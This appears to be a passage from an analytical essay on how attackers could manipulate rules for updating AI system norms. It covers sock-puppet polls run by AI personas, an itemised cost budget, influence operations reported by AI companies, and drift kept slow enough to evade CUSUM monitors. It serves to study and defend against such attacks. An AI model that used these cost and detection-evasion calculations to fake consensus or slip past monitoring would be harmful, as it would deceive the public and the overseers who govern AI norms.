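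The British case doesn't prove that the five accounts caused the notes to disappear. Notes on a prime minister's posts during an election attract many partisan readers, whose ratings could also have removed them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once X displays a note, people with views similar to the author's rate it more favourably and people with opposing views rate it less favourably. This split was much larger for notes that later disappeared. Separating the two explanations would require recalculating the scores without the five accounts and counting how many notes stayed above the threshold.

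It is also unclear who ran the accounts. Their identical wording suggests coordination, but the organiser could have been a party, a foreign government or one enthusiastic supporter. Some of the group's objections were correct, and some of its efforts failed. There is no sign that the accounts pretended to hold opposing views. They seem to have been open partisans blocking a decision that needed support from both sides, which is much easier than the attack in *Gaming Consensus*.

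Indicator had earlier described a similar dispute in India, citing the fact-checking group Logically Facts. A misleading post accused the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi of calling all Hindus violent. Some raters claimed no note was needed, and nine days later the post still had no visible fact check. This outcome required no false identities and perhaps no coordination.

### What carries over to AI norms

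Suppose the developer in the example replaced its five declared groups with viewpoints inferred from answers to the poll's other questions. It would treat each proposed norm change as a note, and the AI system would adopt the change once its i_n had stayed above a threshold for 24 months.

Like declared groups, inferred viewpoints would help mainly against a one-sided faction, and much less against the attacker's proposal, which 45% of every group favours. If the developer set the threshold to match 60% support spread evenly across viewpoints, the attacker would need about 1,040 fakes among the 3,000 respondents, close to the 1,125 needed under a simple test on the total. The attacker needed only 751 under the four-group rule, so inferred viewpoints would be somewhat more secure than that rule, mainly because the attacker would have no small panels to target.

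The risk of faked agreement is greatest when a proposal has strong support on one side and the other side hardly takes part. Few people may answer questions about an obscure norm, such as how an AI system should rank candidates for a transplant, and those who do may mostly agree. A few fake accounts posing as opponents could then make the proposal appear to have support from both sides. A developer could reduce this risk by refusing to score a proposal until enough people with established histories on both sides had answered, although opponents could then stall a change by not answering.

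Any breadth requirement based on inferred viewpoints has a basic weakness, because the evidence that people disagree comes from the respondents whose independence is in doubt. A duration requirement doesn't fix this, because two years of monthly answers give each persona a longer record. If the persona's answers to other questions fit a believable viewpoint, the algorithm will infer that viewpoint with more confidence.

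X's algorithm uses a single axis, and Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more could lead it to bridge differences in tone or humour instead of values. But disputes about AI norms may not follow the main political divide. If a religious minority strongly opposed a change and its members were spread evenly along the political axis, the algorithm would treat their opposition as scattered individual dislike. The change could then pass with broad political support even though that community rejected it almost unanimously.

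Keeping the code and ratings secret would make it harder to fake a viewpoint, because an attacker could not easily check which viewpoint the system had inferred for an account. But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from finding flaws, as researchers were able to do with Community Notes, and honest reformers could not verify that the developer had scored their proposal correctly.

Grouping accounts by verified attributes, such as age or place of residence, avoids manufactured viewpoints because an account can't change its group by changing its answers. But verification excludes people who lack documents or don't want to hand them over, and it threatens the anonymity of those who take part. X shows contributors' work under generated aliases to protect them from retaliation, and Selvam and colleagues argue that requiring verified real-world identities would conflict with that commitment.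 People with unpopular moral views may need the same protection.

Verified attributes can also be poor evidence of disagreement. A political movement with members in every region could satisfy a five-region rule without persuading any opponents. Documents can't reliably confirm some of the divisions that matter most, such as faith or moral outlook. An attacker can also pay real residents of a region to answer as instructed, even if the attacker can't invent fake ones.

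## What would a years-long campaign cost now that AI can run the personas?

To pass the example rule, an attacker needs 751 sock puppets to answer a poll every month for two years. Each needs a *persona*, meaning a consistent identity and history. The attacker has to pay for writing, keeping the personas consistent, phone numbers and network addresses, people to direct the campaign, and new accounts after a takedown. Language models have made the first two much cheaper, but not the phone numbers. Exposed campaigns still relied on people to choose their aims. A replacement account can write fluently on its first day, but its registration date will still be recent.

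### Which costs have fallen

How much AI saves on writing depends on how much each persona has to write. Under the example rule, each account only fills in a questionnaire, and one person can complete all 751 in about 125 hours a month. At about $18 an hour, the wage Selvam and colleagues used, the labour costs $3 per account, or $2,253 a month. Westwood's program completed a survey for about $0.05, which would reduce the monthly total to $38. That is 98% less, but a patient attacker could easily have afforded $2,253 a month.

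The saving is far larger when personas have to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign supporting an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, in which one operator's instructions told each fake account to post 20 times a day. If a person takes three minutes per post, each account takes an hour a day, and 751 accounts would need about 140 full-time workers, at roughly $406,000 a month. If a model can write a post for one cent, the same output costs about $4,500. The three minutes and the one cent are guesses, but the gap is so wide that better figures would hardly change the conclusion. Developers can no longer expect to deter attackers much by adding discussion or written answers to a poll.

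Someone running ten accounts used to need careful records to keep them consistent, such as which one was a nurse and which one disliked the government. A program can now store those details and give them to the model each time it responds, as Westwood's did within a single survey. No published test shows a persona staying consistent for 24 months, but storing a few pages of notes doesn't get harder over time.

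An account's location can expose a persona even when its posts are well written. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists with American or Western identities, but the platform's location settings showed that at least one journalist's accounts were in Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Sellers of fake accounts offer ways around such location labels, which would add to a campaign's cost.

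Campaigns still employ people. One ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that 300 operators in one province were running influence operations, although their teams also used AI models on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. Repetitive work may need fewer people, but someone has to choose the aim, read the results and notice when a platform starts removing accounts.

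### What the swarm paper predicts

A campaign with many tireless personas could differ from older ones in more than price. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- each agent keeps a lasting identity and a memory;
- the agents work towards a common goal without all sounding alike;
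- they adjust as they see how people and platforms respond;
- they need very little human supervision;
- they can operate on several platforms.

The argument about lasting identities matters most for duration requirements. People who run false accounts get tired, change jobs and cost money for every hour they work. AI agents can be present day and night, so Schroeder and colleagues expect them to settle into communities for long periods and shift the conversation gradually. A campaign like that would have to change little about how it operates to outlast a two-year wait.

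They also argue that swarms will be harder to catch. Existing detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as by copying text or posting at the same moment. Agents can vary their words and timing, and present the same view differently to different communities. This could create a synthetic consensus that seems to cross political divides, which is the evidence needed to meet a breadth requirement.

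Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues point to evidence that language models write persuasive, tailored text and have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. They also cite deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But they say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms design their feeds and what they reward. They say one adversary could run thousands of personas, or millions of small experiments to find the best wording. They do not describe an actual campaign with all five properties or estimate what one would cost.

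They suggest that AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, when its posts had no detectable effect on opinions. Those limits may have mattered, but voters may also have been hard to persuade, in which case more posts would not have helped much.

### A hundred personas that didn't try to go viral

The closest known case to a swarm is a commercial service that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) made public in April 2025. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to write replies, keep each persona's political views consistent, and decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the personas supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

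The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. Anthropic concluded that the operator preferred sustained engagement and moderate opinions to a large audience. A patient attacker on a norm update rule would have the same preference, since an account that nobody notices can keep answering. But Anthropic described only the operator's aim, not how long the personas lasted, and did not establish who the clients were. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any government.

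Anthropic banned the operator from using Claude. A ban like that removes the program running the personas, but the personas' accounts stay on X and Facebook until those platforms remove them. The operator can also switch to another model, including one run on their own computers. Under the example rule, an AI company's ban would reset the attacker's count only if the company running the poll learned which respondents to remove.

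Campaigns can come back after exposure. OpenAI wrote about the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024 and was again banning accounts linked to it a year later, according to its report *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The operators had also been using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

### How far the newer campaigns reached

AI companies grade many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays on one platform and reaches nobody new, to Category Six. Several of the cases from 2026 are in the lower half. OpenAI placed two others, the campaign for the cult leader and one in Africa that was probably Russian, at the low end of Category Four. Their social media posts drew little response, but they received that rating because news sites had published some of their articles.

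OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one against American data centres and one against American tariffs and technology policy. Work reports from the first campaign show that its operators wanted persistent, believable accounts that would survive enforcement, and that they kept backups, but most posts drew little or no response. In the second, a group of accounts created in late 2025 had few or no followers, and X suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

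OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign whose main asset was a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, with a website dating from February 2025. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. They filled the site mostly with copied articles; 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked had come from elsewhere on the internet.

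Anthropic's latest collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, described in Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (2026), a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, a similar number of matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. Claude rewrote the same story for readers with different politics, in a format that software could publish automatically.

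The highest rating went to a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation at that level it had disrupted, because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment in public. Its front, the Social Research Center, hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT for internal reports and forged leaks, among other things.

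| Campaign | Output | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service, 2025 (Anthropic) | Over 100 personas | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing viral |
| Chinese police-linked unit, February 2026 (OpenAI) | Over 50,000 posts, by its own count | Fewer than 150 posts passed 300 shares or comments |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns, June 2026 (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or none; Category One |
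| International Burke Institute, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Think tank site, posts, Telegram channels | Few views; channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers; low Category Three |
| French agency, September 2026 (Shivam) | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement; Category Two |
| Social Research Center, October 2026 (CNA) | Research by local staff, forged documents | Comments by politicians; Category Five |

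A user linked to the Russian Rybar network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. The text was similar in both, so the difference probably came from the followers, which the model could not supply.

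These results are good evidence that cheap text alone doesn't attract an audience, but a fake respondent in the example poll doesn't need one. The sample is also skewed towards campaigns that used these companies' models and got caught, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable rather than typical. Operators also exaggerate. CNA reports that the Russian team in Latin America asked ChatGPT to help find incidents the team could claim credit for, so the Chinese user's figures of 300 operators and 50,000 posts may be inflated too.

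### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

A campaign that reaches few people can still persuade those it does reach. University of Zurich researchers tested this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, without telling its users. Over about four months ending in early 2025, the researchers' AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some comments, the AI invented a personal history, such as being a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the test, a second model guessed the other person's age, sex, politics and location from their past posts to tailor the reply.

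Members of the forum mark comments that change their minds. The researchers wrote in a draft of their results that the AI comments earned these marks at three to six times the usual human rate, and that nobody on the forum had said they suspected AI was involved. The experiment caused an outcry over consent after the moderators revealed it in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish.

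The draft never went through peer review, and the forum was a favourable setting because its users ask for counterarguments and expect to reward good ones. Writing a single convincing comment also takes a much less developed persona than answering polls for two years. Reddit said afterwards that its systems had detected many of the accounts, but readers did not notice them, so a developer who relies on honest respondents to report suspicious ones will probably miss most of them.

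### What a fake account costs to open

Most platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a working phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a customer. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks what these sellers charge for more than 500 platforms in every country. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, appeared in Science. The average prices below cover the year to July 2025, and the last column multiplies them by 751.

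| Country of the phone number | One verification | 751 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $3,702 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $2,433 |
| United States | $0.26 | $195 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $75 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $60 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. If a developer's five groups were countries and an attacker needed only four of them, the attacker could skip the most expensive one.

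Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, two platforms where other users can see which country a number comes from. There was no such link on Facebook or Instagram. An attacker working on a norm has no election deadline and can buy when prices are low, though saving 15% on such small sums would make little difference.

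The listed price understates what a working account costs. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. If the buyer pays for failures, a listed price of $0.26 comes to $1.24 per working account at the 21% success rate. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Platforms can also ban the network address behind failed attempts. Governments have begun to act against the market, too. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, while the study was under way, and by that September sellers had suspended Russian numbers because Russia had banned registration by third parties. Governments often have their own equipment and may not use this market.

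If a developer checks phone numbers only at enrolment, the attacker pays once for each account, and 751 American accounts cost between $195 and $930. If every monthly answer requires a new code sent to the same number, the attacker has to keep paying for the numbers. The $3 in Selvam and colleagues' estimate is the cost of keeping one US number for a month.

### Pricing the example rule

At $3 a month each, 751 accounts cost $2,253 a month, or about $54,000 over 24 months if nobody finds them. With a 5% monthly risk of takedown, the clean-run formula gives an average of 48.5 months to finish, which raises the cost to about $109,000, not counting replacement accounts. About 29% of attackers would still finish on the first attempt and pay only the $54,000.

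The $3 comes from an estimate for X, and a norm poll might require more or less than a phone number. The 751 is calculated from the example's group sizes, 45% honest support and 60% threshold. The 5% is an assumption that no measurement supports. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Average months | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | $109,000 |
| Add answers at $0.05 each | 48.5 | $111,000 |
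| Add answers at $6.23 each | 48.5 | $336,000 |
| Accounts cost $1 a month | 48.5 | $36,000 |
| Accounts cost $10 a month | 48.5 | $364,000 |
| Ten times as many accounts | 48.5 | $1.09 million |
| Takedown risk of 1% | 27 | $61,000 |
| Takedown risk of 10% | 115 | $260,000 |
| Takedown risk of 20% | 1,054 | $2.4 million |

At Westwood's $0.05, text adds less than 2% to the total cost, so free models would save the attacker about $1,800 over four years. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the cost. Raising the takedown risk from 5% to 10% multiplies the cost by 2.4 and adds more than five years.

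In the $6.23 row, an answer costs twice as much as the phone number. That row comes from the agent that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues never caught, which an expert had tuned against their tests. An attacker would pay that much only to avoid detection. If the expensive agent cut the monthly risk of takedown from 20% to 5%, the average cost would fall from $2.4 million to $336,000. If it cut the risk only from 10% to 5%, the attacker would spend about $72,000 more than with cheap answers but finish five and a half years sooner. Better models may therefore matter most by reducing the risk of takedown, as Schroeder and colleagues predict, but nobody has measured that effect over months of polling.

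The table also treats the number of accounts and the risk of takedown as unrelated, which understates the attacker's costs for larger groups. Suppose that any one account can expose the whole network, and that 751 accounts together carry a 5% risk each month. Twice as many would carry a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The average wait would then be 110 months and the cost about $496,000, more than four times the original figure for twice the accounts. Requiring larger groups would therefore protect the rule better than simple multiplication suggests. The added protection would be smaller if the attacker could divide the accounts into separate networks that did not expose one another, which AI agents might make easier.

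A fuller budget for the 5% case includes staff and replacements:

| Item | Basis | Cost over 48.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | $3 a month each, borrowed from Selvam and colleagues | $109,000 |
| Answers | $0.05 each, borrowed from Westwood | $1,800 |
| First set and 2.4 replacement sets | $1.24 per account, from the University of Cambridge prices | $3,200 |
| One full-time supervisor | $5,000 a month, assumed | $242,000 |
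| Total | | About $357,000 |

About two thirds of this total is for the supervisor, and about 0.5% is for the text. The total excludes network addresses, for which no price was available, and any labour needed to give new accounts a history. If the poll refused accounts less than six months old, as X does for some raters, a replacement set of accounts would cost another $13,500 in phone numbers while it aged, and the attacker would also lose those months.

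For a government or a large company, $357,000 over four years is a small sum. It comes to about $88,000 a year, while the Rybar user's most ambitious proposal for interference in Africa had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, according to OpenAI. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the proposal, but as a sales pitch it suggests what sellers think a client might pay. Running enough personas would be harder than paying for them, because this attacker needs 751 that all keep answering, and Anthropic's 2025 case involved little more than 100.

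The estimate assumes that each takedown restarts the count of months. An attacker with enough backup accounts already on the panel might lose one set without support ever falling below 60%. A full reserve doubles the phone bill to $4,506 a month, or about $108,000 over 24 months. If one takedown doesn't expose both sets, the attacker would pay almost exactly the total expected without a reserve but finish in half the time. The developer could restart the count whenever it finds a campaign, even if support has not dipped. But opponents of an honest reform could then stop it by planting false supporters for the developer to find.

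Opponents have a cheaper option. They can block a reform that has 70% support with 85 accounts, which have to answer in only one month out of every 24. At $3 each, the accounts cost $255 for that month.

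## Can a norm be moved in steps too small to trigger review?

The difficulty of winning a vote protects a norm only from changes that go to a vote. A developer can't poll five groups for two years over every small adjustment, so a practical rule for updating norms would probably review large changes and let small ones through without review. An attacker could then try to make a large change through a series of small ones.

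### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose the AI system that helps rank kidney patients gives past drinking no weight, and the attacker wants drinking to make up 40% of a patient's score. Feedback from users adjusts the weight every month. Adjustments of more than 2 percentage points go to the 24-month poll, and smaller ones take effect at once.

If the developer compares each month's weight only with the previous month's, an attacker who can bias the feedback can add 2 points a month, and nothing limits the number of steps. The weight reaches 40% after 20 months, four months before the poll could have approved the change even with overwhelming support.

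Comparing the weight with its level a year earlier slows the attacker to 2 points a year, so the same change takes 20 years. In general, a limit of L on movement over the past k months allows L/k a month indefinitely. The sliding-window learner that Kloft and Laskov studied has this weakness too, because its reference point moves with the attacker's changes. To cap the total, the developer has to compare the norm with a fixed version. If that version is the weight at launch, the attacker can move the weight 2 points before having to win the poll.

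The cap holds only while the reference stays fixed. If the developer resets it at every routine revision, the attacker gets another 2 points each time. Two recent versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were about ten weeks apart, and resets at that pace would give the attacker about 10 points a year.

Most norms are sentences, so someone also has to judge how large a change in wording is. But a norm's meaning can shift while its wording stays the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes how this happens in law. Rules are vague at the edges, so a court can stretch a precedent slightly to cover a borderline case, and a later court can start from the stretched version. An AI system that treated its own past decisions as precedents could drift in the same way, and a developer who compared only the written norms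 would find no difference.

### Adding up small changes

Chance also moves a norm estimate up and down. A developer who sets the limit wide enough to ignore these movements leaves room for a slow push in one direction. *Cumulative-sum detection*, or CUSUM, a statistical method from the 1950s, looks for such a push by adding up movements that would be too small to notice individually. Each week, the developer:

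1. measures how far the norm estimate has moved since last week;
2. subtracts an allowance, set at half the weekly drift the developer wants to catch;
3. adds the result to a running score;
4. sets the score back to zero if it has fallen below zero;
5. investigates if the score has reached a chosen limit.

With an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 2 and weekly movements of +0.3, +1.2, −0.4, +1.5, +0.9 and +1.1, the score goes 0, 0.7, 0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 and triggers the alarm in week six. The estimate never moved by more than 1.5 in a week, but it rose in each of the last three. This score detects only upward drift, so the developer needs a second one for downward drift.

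A limit of 2 would cause too many false alarms in practice. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but gives a real attacker more time.

### How far a careful attacker gets before the alarm

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) works out how much an attacker can gain from this trade-off. The attacker in its model knows how often the detector gives false alarms and chooses a drift slow enough to stay hidden.

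To apply the result to norms, treat the norm estimate as the process being monitored. In ordinary times it wanders at random, and the unit of measurement is the standard deviation of its weekly change, roughly the size of a typical week's movement. The attacker adds a steady drift of μ units a week. Let γ be the average number of weeks between false alarms and h the limit on the score, after multiplying each week's contribution by μ. Then

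γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1), and

average weeks to catch the attacker = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

The developer decides how many false alarms are tolerable, which fixes γ. The first equation then gives h, and the second gives the delay. Multiplying the delay by μ gives the distance the attacker moves the norm before the alarm, which Ramtin and colleagues call the damage. With one false alarm every 400 weeks, or just under eight years, the equations give:

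| Drift per week | Average weeks to alarm | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 352 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 225 | 11.3 |
| 0.165 | 93 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

An attacker who moves a norm by a full unit a week has less than nine weeks before triggering an alarm. One who moves it by 0.01 units a week has almost seven years, hardly less than the wait for a false alarm, but shifts the norm very little in that time. The most damaging rate of drift is between these two.

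Ramtin and colleagues proved that this drift is of order 1/√γ a week, and that total movement before detection grows as √γ. The square root appears because random movements partly cancel, so over γ weeks they typically carry the estimate about √γ units from where it began. A drift of 1/√γ a week also adds up to √γ in that time, so the chance movement hides it.

If false alarms occur once every γ weeks on average and the norm drifts by exactly 1/√γ a week, detection takes an average of 0.563γ weeks, during which the norm moves by 0.563√γ. For γ = 400, that is 225 weeks and about 11 units. Making false alarms four times rarer, at one every 1,600 weeks, doubles the movement to about 22.5 units. The worst case is a drift of about 3.3/√γ a week, which moves the norm by 0.77√γ before detection. A developer willing to investigate one false alarm a year would limit the worst-case movement to about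 5.5 units, compared with 15.4 at one false alarm every 400 weeks.

The importance of a 15.4-unit shift depends on how steady the estimate is. The attacker gains about 3 percentage points before the alarm if the weight on drinking typically moves by 0.2 points a week, and about 15 if it typically moves by a full point.

These figures cover the movement before one alarm. If the reviewers restore the old norm, the attacker has to start again. But CUSUM doesn't identify the cause of drift, so honest changes of opinion will set it off too. Reviewers who find no false accounts might accept the new position and reset the score, which would let the attacker move the norm another 15.4 units. Repeated alarms would at least be suspicious, because an attacker moving the norm at the most damaging rate would cause about four in the time that chance causes one.

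The result also assumes that the drift is known in advance, since μ is part of the score, but a real developer has to guess it. Suppose the developer sets the allowance for a drift of one unit a week, still with a false alarm every 400 weeks, and the attacker moves the norm at 0.165 units a week. The average delay before detection rises from 93 weeks to about 138, and the movement from 15.4 units to about 23. This increase of about 50% is a serious loss but doesn't make the detector useless.

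The assumption about chance matters more. In the model, random movements accumulate, so the norm could wander 20 units in 400 weeks without an attacker. If opinion is instead steady and the weekly movements are mostly polling error, a long average will expose a drift much sooner. In either case, comparing the norm with a fixed past norm limits the total movement, whether an attacker or chance caused it.

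Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested detectors that weren't given the drift in advance. Hong took AI agents trained to move simulated bodies and corrupted their readings of their own speed by an amount that grew with every step. Below a certain rate of drift the detectors almost never reacted, and above it they almost always did. For one type of detector, that rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.012 per step depending on the body and the settings, so a developer couldn't rely on a threshold measured on another system. Each run lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slowest drifts may have gone undetected only because the test ended.

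### Steps that each win an honest vote

An attacker can also submit every step to a poll and win each one. Campaigners often describe this strategy using the *Overton window*, the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without losing public support. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. An attacker would propose something just inside the window, wait for people to get used to it, and then propose the next step. But the window only describes which ideas are currently acceptable, and it doesn't explain why accepting one step should make the next one easier.

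The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Slippery Slope June*, on his group blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that one decision can lead to another through several different processes, many of which have little to do with changes in moral attitudes. The blog series is based on his article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003).

In one kind of slippery slope, nobody has to change their mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) uses the example of marijuana, which a country could leave legal, ban with light enforcement, or ban with harsh enforcement. Some people would prefer that it stay legal but, once it is banned, would rather see the ban strictly enforced than widely ignored.

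The kidney norm could work the same way. The system could ignore past drinking, count what patients report about it, or count it and check their medical records. Some people would prefer to ignore drinking but, if it has to count, want the records checked so that honest patients don't lose out to liars. Suppose opinion in every group divides like this:

| Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
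|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ignore drinking | Check records | Trust patients |
| 40% | Trust patients | Ignore drinking | Check records |
| 30% | Check records | Trust patients | Ignore drinking |

The attacker wants to replace the current norm, which ignores drinking, with one that checks the records. That change gets 30% in a direct vote and fails. So the attacker first proposes trusting patients' reports, which gets 70%, and two years later proposes checking the records instead, which gets 60%. Both steps pass the example rule without any fake accounts or insincere answers, but 70% of people end up with a norm they like less than the original.

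The attacker only chose the order of the proposals. Since 70% would still prefer to ignore drinking, someone could propose going back and win, but that would take another two years. Asking people to compare the second step with the original norm as well as the current one would have exposed the problem before the change took effect.

Other mechanisms depend on how people react to small proposals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* gives the example of someone who feels strongly about a ban on .50-calibre rifles. A neighbour who doesn't expect the ban to lead to further restrictions may think this person a bit extreme, so people who worry about later steps have a reason to keep quiet about the first. In a norm poll, opponents might not bother to answer a question about 2 points of weight.

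A small step can also change who decides the next one. *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives examples that include voter eligibility and supermajority requirements. For AI norms, the equivalents would be changes to who can join a panel, which groups count, or how large a change must be to need review. If the rule treats these as minor technical changes, an attacker might do better to start with them than with the norm itself.

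### Do people accept gradual change more readily?

Reviewers might catch a slow campaign that the arithmetic doesn't flag, unless they also fail to notice gradual change. The usual illustration is a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Volokh repeats the story in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, but says he hasn't checked it.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported seemingly direct evidence. In their first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but one round in ten was checked, and they lost $5 if they had approved a bad estimate in that round.

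Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen the jump approved 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates for two such rounds were 43% and 12%. Participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump.

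This would be worrying for any norm update rule that relies on human reviewers, but the result hasn't held up. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study, and it didn't confirm the original findings. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on their joint work, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had helped collect the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

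Harvard Business School's internal investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* reports that she still denies wrongdoing. The penny-jar paper does not appear to be one of the four, and a failed replication doesn't imply misconduct. When Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and their co-authors repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the papers replicated.

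Experiments on whether small steps lead people into misconduct have had conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* covers four experiments on bribery with the opposite result. In the first, 86 students played construction executives bidding for a contract. Some could invite an official to a banquet and later offer a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. Severe bribery was more common among those who could offer the holiday straight away.

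None of this is good evidence that people generally fail to notice gradual moral change. The bribery and cheating experiments concern what people do themselves, whereas a reviewer judges a change that somebody else proposes. The penny-jar study came closer to that situation, but it is the one that failed to replicate. Reviewers may still miss a slow campaign simply because each month's paperwork covers only that month's change.

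### Views that become sayable overnight

Some norms change quickly because people learn what others already think. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied this around the 2016 US presidential election in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. They offered participants a reward for letting them donate to an anti-immigration organisation on the participants' behalf. Some expected their choice to stay anonymous, while others expected the surveyor to learn of it.

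Participants were significantly less likely to accept when they thought the surveyor would know. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them information that made Donald Trump seem more popular, and again after he won. In a second experiment, participants divided money with another person and could punish that person for supporting a view they disliked. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people judged someone less harshly for expressing such a view publicly if most people around that person shared it. They were not similarly lenient toward someone who held the view only in private.

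The online experiment included 1,600 people, according to the American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020). The Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change* notes that the finding about Trump's popularity applies to strongly pro-Trump areas. The finding may therefore not hold in places where his victory gave people weaker evidence of their neighbours' views.

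An attacker could exploit this effect without moving slowly. If sock puppets made an unpopular view look common in published poll results, people who already held it might start to say so, and some of the fake support would become real. The effect should be weak in anonymous polls, where respondents have little reason to hide their views, and matter more in public consultations and signed comments. It is also a reason for developers to be careful about publishing monthly results while a campaign might be under way.

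### Honest reform also comes in steps

Treating small steps as a sign of manipulation would cast suspicion on some of the best moral changes in history. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed the act abolishing slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, but forced many of the freed people to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. British women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. In both cases, reformers accepted partial gains and kept pressing for more.

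Gradualness is useful evidence of manipulation only if attackers use it much more often than honest reformers do. Suppose 90% of manipulated changes and 80% of honest ones come in steps, and that one proposed change in ten is manipulated. Learning that a change came in steps then raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to about 11%. These percentages are invented, but no realistic figures would make gradualness strong evidence unless honest reform were usually sudden.

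Reaching an outcome that nobody announced does not prove bad faith. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission was concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official may have been hiding a plan, or the commission may have changed its mind as evidence and opinion changed.

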